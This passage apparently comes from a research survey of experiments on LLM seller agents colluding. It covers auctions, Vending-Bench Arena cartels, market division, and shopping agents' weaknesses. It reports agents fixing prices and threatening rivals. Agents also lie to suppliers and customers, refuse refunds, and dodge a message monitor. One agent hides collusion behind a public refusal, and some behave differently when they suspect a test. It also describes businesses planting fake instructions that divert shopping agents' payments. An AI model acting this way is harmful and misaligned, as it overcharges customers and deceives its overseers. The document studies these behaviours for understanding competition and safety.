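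To test the effect of retraining separately, researchers would retrain one copy of the foundation model on results from markets where both sellers had followed its advice, and another on the same number of results from markets where only one seller had. Cao and Hu's model predicts that the first copy will drift towards high prices if its advice is reliable enough and its initial propensity to recommend high prices is not too low, while the second will drift towards low prices. After each test, the researchers should force a price cut to distinguish collusion from a shared mistake.

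## Whether seller agents that can talk agree on prices and keep to them

Sellers who want to collude have to agree on a price and then resist undercutting each other. In the tacit-pricing experiments, agents could do both only through the prices they set. Agents that can write to each other can agree on a price in one message. But a promise to hold that price doesn't change what a seller would earn by breaking it, so it is less clear that talking helps them keep to it.

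### Five sellers with a message channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five seller agents and five buyer agents. A lot costs each seller $80 and is worth $100 to each buyer. A session lasts 30 rounds, and each agent can trade one lot per round. Buyers post bids and sellers post asks, the lowest prices they will accept. The auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The price is halfway between the two, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 give a price of $93.

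Each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it before the next round. The sellers' instructions were to maximise profit by the end of the session, with no suggestion of how to use the messages. The table shows results for sellers built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The last column is approximate because it is profit divided by the average margin over $80.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades, out of 150 |
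|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could write to each other asked for higher prices. Their asks stayed above $90 on average and moved closer together over the session, whereas sellers that couldn't write to each other stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. One seller wrote in the opening round, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now".

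The cartel does not seem to have raised the sellers' profits, because many of the buyers, who were also agents, refused the higher prices, and the number of trades fell by nearly half. By the same rough arithmetic, the buyers' combined gain fell from about $980 to about $410, so both sides did worse. With ten sessions per condition, the ranges for trade price and profit overlap, so those results are less certain than the rise in asks.

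With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply matches demand at any price between $80 and $100. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it splits the gain from trade equally, but a price above $90 is not by itself evidence of collusion. The differences between conditions are more informative.

The choice of model made some difference. In sessions that included buyers of both kinds, sellers built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised more readily than those built on GPT-4.1 and earned less in total, $536 compared with $603. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers earned the most, $638, at an average price of $89.37. The ranges overlap here as well, but, as in Lee's pricing markets, there is no sign that mixing models hurt the sellers.

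In the oversight condition, an added agent read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion from 1 to 4. The sellers knew about the monitoring, and after a score of 4 they could send at most five characters per message for the rest of the session. Some kept trying, with messages such as "wait" or a single downward arrow. Prices fell, but the experiment does not show whether the warning, the monitoring or the character limit was responsible. One seller planned to sound out its rivals "without signaling collusion or price fixing", which suggests that an overseer who reads only the messages will miss some attempts.

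Pressure from a superior had a stronger effect than monitoring. When a message from the CEO warned sellers that they would be "decommissioned" if they did not keep healthy margins, average trade prices rose above $96 whether or not anyone was monitoring. But the message also said that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades. A seller can do well on that measure by trading rarely at a high price, so some of the increase probably came from sellers pursuing a badly chosen target. In one session, the sellers kept to their agreement even though it had earned them nothing. Nobody had traded by the tenth round, but one seller was still asking $96.77 for the sake of "coalition stability".

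### Thirteen models and an optional chat

A 2025 forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of models in a similar auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Each agent was instructed to maximise its cumulative profit and given a messaging system described as "analogous to WhatsApp", which it did not have to use. The prompt did not mention coordination. OpenAI's o3 then scored each game log for illegality out of 10.

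All 13 models had some games with a score of 7 or more. The share of such games ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached 71%, against 26% for its ordinary model V3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, reached only 39%. Some sellers not only set a price floor but also took turns winning the best trade. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4 seller told the others that they had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83 and should keep their asks at 85.

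These percentages are based on another language model's judgments of what agents wrote, and don't measure how much buyers overpaid. They also include conduct that is hard to call a cartel, since several of the quoted examples are deals between one buyer and one seller, such as "I'll ask 70, you bid 70". Such a deal is ordinary bargaining unless it shuts out other traders. The auction rules encouraged these deals because trades cleared at the midpoint between bid and ask, as in Agrawal and colleagues' market.

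The prompt may also have made collusion more likely. It described the agent as purely an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks. An agent could reasonably infer that it was not responsible for complying with the law. As a next step, the post suggests testing an explicit rule against coordinating prices.

### A year in the vending-machine business

Auctions of 8 or 30 rounds leave little time for agreements to break down and form again. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, runs much longer simulations. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, and a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the model in the prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the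 end of the year, so paying refunds or dealing honestly with suppliers helps its score only if doing so brings in money.

Vending-Bench Arena adds competition by having several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other and trade goods, but each has its own score. In the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the agents were also told that only the most profitable would continue operating and the others would be shut down, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*.

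Andon Labs did not set out to study misconduct. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said in a conference talk that an ordinary business goal can make unacceptable strategies attractive (AI Engineer, 2026). He gave the example of tax fraud, which makes people richer if they get away with it.

The first widely reported cartel came in February 2026. According to the site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to fix prices at $2.50 and $3.00.

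Its successor, Opus 4.8, fixed prices less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but one of its cartels is the clearest case in the series of an agreement that lasted. Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone might report it, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted a rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It often threatened a price war against rivals that left the agreed price. In one email it warned that it and an ally had larger reserves than the seller that had cut its prices. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment reacted only mildly to price cuts, whereas an agent that can write can announce its retaliation in advance.

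In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, released in June, was the only model to propose a cartel, but it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations in a different set of business scenarios. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than twice Opus 4.8's, so sending more emails doesn't fully explain the difference.

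Counting cartels can miss some collusion. NeuronFeed reports that in one case Fable 5 told a rival that it "can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while reasoning privately that matching its rivals' higher prices would probably maximise everyone's profit. An investigator who had only the emails would see a firm refusing to break the law, even though buyers would still pay the higher price.

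### The price floor that fell by a cent

In the July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents wrote to each other under human names. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), they knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones. They could also send complaints to a management address, which always replied that it had received the complaint and might or might not act on it, but never acted on any.

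All three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, calling the move competitive rather than fraudulent, and then matched the price. Сизов reports that Sol responded by asking management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for going below the agreed floor.

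The floor was weak because a seller could gain much more by undercutting it than it would lose once the others matched the cut. Assume that every customer buys the cheapest drink and that sellers with equal prices split the customers equally. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns a third of the $0.65 margin, or about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller that cuts to $2.14 earns 64 cents per customer until the others respond. If they match the cut a day later and everyone stays at $2.14, the seller that cut first loses only a third of a cent per customer each day, so its gain from the first day would offset 127 days at the lower price.

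Matching a cut is therefore a poor punishment. If the rivals had instead cut their prices to their cost of $1.50, Sol would have lost its one-day gain within two days. But this threat could have protected the floor only if Sol had expected it beforehand, and the rivals would have had to give up their own profits to carry it out.

Press accounts often give the wrong result for this round. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that is its average from running a machine alone. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second, behind Sol, with about $7,000, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The table shows the two tests separately and includes the next round, which Andon Labs reported in September.

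| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| **July round** | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | – | About $3,200 |
| **September round** | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

### Willing to collude, unable to keep it up

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had also proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and ways to split up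 products.

These results partly support both those who expect agents to collude by default and those who are sceptical. A profit goal and an email account can be enough to start a cartel, but keeping it going is harder. The six games had 14 broken truces, so sellers apparently kept making new agreements after old ones had failed.

The count of 11 doesn't show that Opus 5 was the least reliable partner. A model that breaks 11 of 30 truces is more reliable than one that breaks both of the two it joins. Comparing the models' reliability would require knowing how many truces each one joined, but how long each truce lasted would matter more to buyers.

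Prices can also stay high after a truce breaks. When Sol undercut its partners, the price fell from $2.15 to $2.14, still 64 cents above what the drink cost the sellers. Buyers save only a cent per drink unless further cuts follow. Opus 4.8's successful cartel could therefore have cost customers more or less than the failed truces did, depending on how soon those truces broke and how far prices then fell.

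Two features of the Arena probably make cartels less stable than they would be in a real market. The agents know when the year ends, so on the last day they don't have to fear retaliation. If they all expect price cuts that day, keeping prices high the day before earns no reward either, and the same reasoning can undo the agreement on earlier days. Real shops rarely know their last day of trading. When the prompt threatens to shut down all but the most profitable agents, they also compete for rank. A cartel that adds $1,000 to every seller's balance changes nobody's rank, but breaking the agreement can move a seller up. Real shops normally care about their own profit, even if a rival does equally well.

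Results from the metals auction and the Arena suggest that an agent's target affects whether it keeps to agreed prices. In the auction, GPT-4.1 sellers who believed that management was tracking their average price held out for high prices without making a sale. In the Arena, agents judged on their final bank balance undercut each other for a day's extra customers. The models and markets also differed, so only an experiment that changed the target alone could confirm this. A seller agent rewarded for margin per sale could be more likely to keep to a cartel's prices than one rewarded for total profit.

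### A round without cartels

In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games, and none colluded. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Its predecessor had been in a cartel in every game, so the tendency to collude can change from one version to the next.

The three models did well without cartels, which shows that a seller agent can make money in this market without colluding. Their average balances add up to about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the three models in July. This isn't evidence that collusion lowers profits, because they may have been better at buying and stocking.

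These models stayed out of cartels but were dishonest in other ways. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers about what others had charged it and refused customers' refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 lied to rivals.

An agent's reason for refusing to collude matters because it may not apply in a real market. Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 usually turned down unethical actions because of the possible consequences. In one case it skipped a proposal to raise prices together as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that refuses only to avoid punishment may start colluding once it learns that nobody acts on complaints. The July agents could have learned this from management's replies.

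### Whether the models are only playing a game

All this evidence may be a poor guide to how the models would treat real customers, because they may have known that no real customer was paying. People bluff in poker and lie in strategy games without cheating their customers at work. Some of the models' own reasoning suggests that they knew. Before joining its cartel, Opus 4.8 wrote that coordinating prices by message "is allowed in this sim". Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were part of the simulation.

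Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, went further in the solo test. According to a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recalled from the benchmark's research paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were part of the test. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th.

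But a model that believes a market is simulated may still object to collusion. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", though later in the same run it considered proposing price-fixing as "market stabilization".

Suspicion can also make a model behave better than it would in a real shop, because a model that thinks it is taking a safety test has a reason to refuse to join a cartel. The objection applies to the clean September round as much as to the July cartels. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals could reflect better training or a better guess about the test's purpose.

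A deployed agent will not always know whether its shop is real or simulated, because both reach it as text about stock, sales and emails. A model that colludes whenever it believes its customers are imaginary would cost real customers money if it mistook a real shop for a simulation.

Researchers could sort the games in their existing records by whether a model wrote that it suspected a test before the first proposal to form a cartel. If models that hadn't written this colluded just as often, the objection would be weaker, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

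The message channel may depart further from real commerce. Each of these studies let rival sellers message each other privately, which few firms would knowingly allow. A firm can block its agent from emailing competitors, but a seller agent that gives quotes to shopping agents has to answer strangers. In the earlier dishwasher example, a rival shop's agent could pose as a buyer, ask for a price and add a suggestion about next week's prices.

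Andon Labs also tests agents with real money, and it drew on its experience with real vending machines to design Vending-Bench 2. In its newer *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. One early venture, a Christmas site, made four sales and lost $177. Each business sells something different, so they have no common price to fix. A real-money test of cartels would need several agents selling the same product, and the researchers would have to step in before any agreement took effect, because it would overcharge real customers.

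## Whether seller agents divide products and customers among themselves

GPT-5.6 Sol broke the Arena's price floor by selling the same drink for a cent less than its rivals. Sellers can avoid undercutting each other through market division, which means leaving each other separate products, areas or customers. Claude Opus 5 proposed splitting up products in the Arena. Human firms also divide markets. In 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for conduct that included dividing up areas, as Xu, Zhang and Zhao note in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024).

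### Why staying out can be easier than holding a price

Sellers who want a common high price have to pick one, revise it when costs change and settle who may give discounts. If they divide the market instead, they only need to know which of them sells which product, and each can then set its own monopoly price without consulting the others.

Breaches are also easier to spot when sellers divide customers among themselves. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) argued that a cartel's central problem is catching members who cut prices in secret. If each buyer is assigned to one seller, a seller gains little by secretly discounting to its own buyers, and a sale to a rival's buyer reveals the breach.

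Suppose two firms can each make two goods, A and B. Each unit costs 50 to make, and the price of each good is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the firms' combined output of that good. This is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the price adjusts until buyers take everything. If a firm makes q units of a good and its rival makes r, the firm's profit on that good is q × (50 − (q + r)/2), which is highest at q = 50 − r/2. When both firms choose quantities this way, each makes 33.3 units of each good.

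| | Each firm makes | Price of each good | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing in both goods | 33.3 of A and 33.3 of B | 66.67 | 1,111 |
| One good each | 50 of its own good | 75 | 1,250 |
| Sharing both goods, with restraint | 25 of A and 25 of B | 75 | 1,250 |

Dividing the goods and sharing them with restraint are equally profitable, but a firm gains more from cheating when the goods are divided. Its best deviation is to make 25 units of its rival's good, which adds 312.5 to its profit for one round. When firms share both goods, the best deviation is to raise output of each from 25 to 37.5 units. This adds only 156.25, because the extra output also lowers the price of units the firm was already selling. By the earlier condition, division requires a discount factor of at least 0.69, while sharing requires only 0.53.

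So division takes more patience, and its advantage has to come from making cheating easier to detect and leaving firms less to agree on. Under the earlier formula for cheating that rivals sometimes miss, division is easier to sustain if a firm is more than twice as likely to notice an intrusion as to notice overproduction. That seems plausible where demand fluctuates, because a firm that shares a good may not be able to tell a rival's extra output from a drop in demand, while a sole seller can see at once that another firm is selling its good.

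### Two firms that chose what to make

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) put language-model agents into this market, with the same price formula and a limit of 100 units per firm per round. In the main runs, each firm could make one good for 40 and another for 50, and the cheaper good differed between firms. Other runs used costs of 49 and 50, or 50 for every good.

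The agents could not communicate or see each other's profits. They saw recent prices and their own output, profits and market share, and kept files of plans and insights like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment. For the paper's first version, Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in runs of 50 rounds, a number the agents did not know. For the May 2025 revision, they tested six other models: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

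They measured specialisation by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a firm's outputs divided by their average. With two goods, this equals the difference between the outputs divided by their sum, so a firm that makes equal amounts of both scores 0 and a firm that makes only one scores 1. In the revision, they also measured how far one firm dominates each good and compared this with a consumer surplus ratio, in which lower values mean more harm to buyers.

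In all 10 runs with unequal costs, the GPT-4o agents specialised more than competing firms would. In 8 of them, each firm settled on roughly 80 units of the good that cost it less to make and 5 of the other, and rarely tried anything else. When costs were equal, the firms made similar amounts of both goods, though the amounts differed more than theory predicts. The revised paper also shows division with the Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini models.

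### Efficient specialisation or collusion

Some specialisation is desirable here, because each firm wastes 10 on every unit it makes of its expensive good. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the agents with the one-round Nash equilibrium, in which firms already favour their cheap good, and treat specialisation beyond that level as market division.

The comparison does not suffice. The price formula and costs imply the following outcomes.

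| | Own cheap good | Other good | Specialisation | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 46.7 | 26.7 | 0.27 | 63.33 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| Full collusion | 60 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Most efficient production | 100 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| GPT-4o agents in 8 of 10 runs | 80 | 5 | 0.88 | 57.50 | 1,438 | 3,613 |

Full collusion and the most efficient outcome both score 1 on this measure, so output and price are needed to tell the best result for buyers from the worst in the table. In most of the GPT-4o runs, buyers paid less than they would have if the firms had competed, and the firms earned slightly less. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the agents often produced too much to exploit their position, but these figures show no harm to buyers.

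Fear of retaliation also isn't needed to explain why the agents stayed out of each other's goods. When one firm floods a good with 80 units, the other can earn at most 50 per round from it, by making 10 units. Making only 5 units earns 37.5, which is just 12.5 less. The agents' main mistake was making too much of their own goods, where each could have earned about 250 more per round by cutting its output from 80 units to 57.5.

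The revision has better evidence of harm. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote that its rival had almost left product B, which the agent could now sell at 70, the fully collusive price. It also planned to watch for "sudden retaliation" in the other product. A Claude agent whose rival had abandoned product A noted a price of 72.50. But the rival was making 85 units of product B, which would have pushed B's price down to 57.50 or lower, so only the buyers of product A were overpaying. Another Claude agent planned to re-enter a product as soon as its rival cut back, as a competitor would.

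The revised prompt may have encouraged agents to divide products among themselves. It included advice that making little or none of a product might be justified, especially when its cost was high. An honest firm could well give its agents that advice, but its presence in the prompt makes specialisation less surprising.

Runs with equal costs are a cleaner test of collusion, because specialising then saves no money. But a firm may still leave a good only because its rival makes so much of it that the price falls. One Claude agent considered making up to 95 units of product A and dropping product B, whose price had fallen below its cost of 50. The agent also wondered whether its rival was trying to divide the market, but a price below cost is weak evidence of a working cartel.

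Newer models specialise too. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran 90 markets of this kind with GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these runs, which were the baseline for a test of enforced rules, they rated collusion "severe" in 50% of cases and at least "strong" in 71%. Whether the firms shared a model made little difference in this experiment, perhaps because their different costs determined which good each would take.

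Their ratings use specialisation and market shares, so they have the same weakness as the original. A firm making 80 units of one good and 5 of the other would count as severe, and so would the most efficient outcome. Profits do not suggest successful cartels either. Two competing firms would together earn about 2,889 per round, so they would earn the average total of 79,829 per run in fewer than 28 rounds. The agents could look back over 30 rounds. If the runs lasted at least that long, the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

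A direct test would make one firm put 25 units into its rival's good for a round, then check whether the rival responds by moving into the first firm's good and whether the first firm ends up worse off. Nobody has yet reported this test for market division, but Tran and Yu (2026) run a similar one on prices in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copy a running market, make one agent cheat in the copy for one period, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and the original. Of nine language-model agents that set prices from a prompt alone, only one punished the cheating.

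### Leaving each other's customers alone

Customers are harder to divide than products, because a seller has to know which customers usually buy from a rival. Unlike a shop with one posted price, a seller agent that quotes privately can treat those customers differently if it sees a delivery address, an account or a record of earlier purchases. It could quote them a high price or report that the item is out of stock. If the rival's agent does the same, each seller keeps its own customers and charges them a high price, without the agents exchanging a message.

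Efficient specialisation can also look like an agreement to divide customers. Suppose two shops on opposite sides of a city can each supply a dishwasher at a cost of $500 nearby and $520 across the city, and every customer will pay up to $600. If the shops compete, the nearer one wins each sale at about $520, the lowest price at which the other could cover its costs. If they have divided the city, the farther shop quotes $620 and the nearer one charges $600. Each shop serves the same customers either way, so an authority can't tell from who buys where whether the shops are colluding. The farther shop's $620 quote is better evidence, because the shop could earn almost $80 by quoting just under $600. An authority could look for such quotes by sending requests that differ only in the customer's address or previous seller.

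Personalised offers make it harder, though not impossible, for rivals to detect price cuts. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of a hundred. A seller could therefore hide a few discounts to large buyers more easily than hundreds to small ones.

A seller can also infer that a rival has offered a discount when a regular customer leaves. In Stigler's model with two sellers and 100 regular buyers, 95% of whom normally return to the same seller, a secret price-cutter can raise its sales by about 3% before its rival grows suspicious. If only 80% normally return, it can gain nearly 6%. Private quotes therefore weaken an agreement on a common price more than an agreement to divide customers, because a seller can see that it has lost a regular customer even if it can't see the rival's quote.

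Dividing customers this way works best for groceries, office supplies and other repeat purchases. Dishwasher buyers rarely have a regular shop to return to, and Stigler thought it impractical for sellers to divide buyers who change constantly. A shopping agent that compared every shop before each purchase would also weaken the division, especially if it didn't tell the shops where its user last bought.

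Simpler pricing programs have learned to divide customers. Xu and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers that saw a label on each arriving customer and quoted a price. In one set of runs, the labels carried no information, because every customer would pay the same amount. With 2 to 16 labels, the sellers still ended up charging different prices for more than 86% of the labels. With two labels, 46% of the labels had a cheaper seller that still charged at least half of what customers would pay.

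The programs did not remember past prices, so they could not have been punishing intrusions. To share a group of customers at a high price, both programs must choose the same price, whereas a division only requires one to be cheaper. Profits from a program's own customers also raise its estimates for the prices it quotes to everyone else, which makes it less likely to revise a high quote to its rival's customers. This depends on how Q-learning updates its table, and the programs took about five million periods on average to converge, so language models might not behave the same way.

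Dividing customers more finely did not make buyers worse off. When customers differed in how much they would pay, the sellers captured 74% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competing firms if they used no labels, but only 26% if each used 16. But firms might not choose that many labels. When Xu and colleagues let each firm choose its number of labels, the only stable outcome was for one seller to use four and the other to use one, which gave firms the highest joint profit and buyers the smallest gain.

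### Taking turns to win

Sellers can divide contracts over time through bid rotation, in which they take turns to win and the others deliberately bid too high. Suppose two sellers alternate, and each contract earns the winner 1,000. A seller that lets its rival win earns nothing now, then 1,000 in the next period and every second period after that. Those earnings are worth 1,000δ / (1 − δ²) today, where δ is the present value of 1 earned next period. If the seller takes the rival's contract instead, it earns at most 1,000 and nothing afterwards, provided the two then compete the profit away. Waiting is therefore at least as profitable when δ is about 0.62 or more. The threshold would be 0.5 if the sellers could split every contract equally. Public buyers that open sealed bids in front of everyone make rotation easier to sustain, because the losing sellers learn immediately who broke the agreement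 and at what price.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language-model agents divide customers among themselves or take turns winning bids. The collusion experiments in Ren and colleagues' November 2026 survey cover prices, quantities and the metals auction by Agrawal and colleagues. Every seller in that auction could trade in every round, so sellers had little reason to take turns. The closest evidence is the forum post described earlier, in which some sellers took turns winning the best trade, but those sellers could talk to each other in a chat channel.

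It would not be hard to test whether seller agents divide customers among themselves. Researchers could give two seller agents identical costs and a stream of requests from named buyers, and randomly assign each buyer's first purchase to one of the sellers. If buyers then stayed with that seller at prices well above those in a control group in which sellers couldn't see buyers' names, differences in cost or location could not explain it. The researchers could then make one agent win over one of the other's customers with a low quote, and see whether the other agent went after the first agent's customers or only cut its price to win the lost customer back.

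## Whether shopping agents bargain well enough to hold prices down

Most of the pricing experiments simulated buyers with a formula in which a seller that cut its price always gained customers. Real shopping agents respond to price cuts less reliably. An agent that buys from the first acceptable seller can miss a cheaper one, and an agent that haggles badly may pay more than its user would have. Both weaknesses let sellers charge more, whether or not they collude.

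### A market with 100 customers and 300 businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which 100 customer agents bought from 300 business agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent could search a directory, write to businesses, receive priced proposals and pay for one.

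The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

gain = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items usually cost $20 in total, their value is $40, so a complete order at $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. The same order at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for leaves them $18 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses. It depends much more on finding a suitable business than on finding a cheap one, so high consumer welfare is weak evidence of hard bargaining.

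Search quality made a large difference. With keyword search, agents wrote their own queries and received results in pages of ten. The commercial models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than they would have by picking the cheapest business with the right menu without knowing what extras it offered. When each agent instead received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare.

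When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses did not generally do better. Extra sellers make collusion harder in theory, but they can't help a customer whose agent never contacts them.

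Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or text disguised as instructions to the agent. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they did affect GPT-4o and two smaller open models, and the fake instructions often diverted all of those models' payments to the manipulative business. A seller that can win orders this way has little need to cut its price.

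Shopping agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues report that this gives response speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but in the contractor market it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

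It is less clear how much taking the first proposal cost customers. In a companion test of listing order, the three competing businesses were identical. If they were also identical in the test of proposal order, taking the first proposal was sensible. But an agent that pays before a second proposal arrives can't check whether the second is cheaper.

*Magentic Marketplace* did not test collusion. It drew each business's menu prices independently, and neither buyers nor sellers learned from earlier orders, so sellers could not raise prices together or punish a price cut.

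### What an agent does with eight prices in front of it

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, agents saw eight Amazon products at once, in two rows of four on one page, and bought one. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, 500 times in each of eight categories.

Agents favoured products in the top row of the page. A seller that moved up from the bottom row could roughly double its price without losing orders when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and could charge about 17% more when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still had a strong effect when agents read a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page.

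Shopping agents sometimes missed small price cuts. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Older models did worse with a 1% discount, with GPT-4o failing more than 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63%. A 10% discount reduced the errors considerably. In the earlier two-seller example, a seller cheating on the cartel took the whole market by cutting its price by a cent. If the buyers were agents like these, it would have to cut its price further to win the same orders, which makes cheating less attractive.

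The agents were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. For a product with a small share of sales, a 1% price rise reduced orders by about 1.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and 2.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If e is this percentage, a seller maximises its profit by charging

price = cost × e / (e − 1).

A product that costs $10 to supply would therefore sell for about $26 to Claude Sonnet 4 agents and $18.40 to Gemini agents, even without collusion. These figures are probably too high for a shopper who cares about price, because the prompt gave no preferences and asked for something suitable for a typical person. The agents became substantially more price-sensitive when told to put price first.

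Agents could also concentrate their orders on a few products. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models, and some brands of stapler never sold. Sellers could shift these shares without changing the price. When another model rewrote one product's description, that product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the best one added 23.6 points. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially changed what shopping agents chose.

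### Haggling over a broken bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed 69 people in the San Francisco office about what they would sell, what they wanted and what they would pay. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

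Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The deals were real in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and people then exchanged the goods in person.

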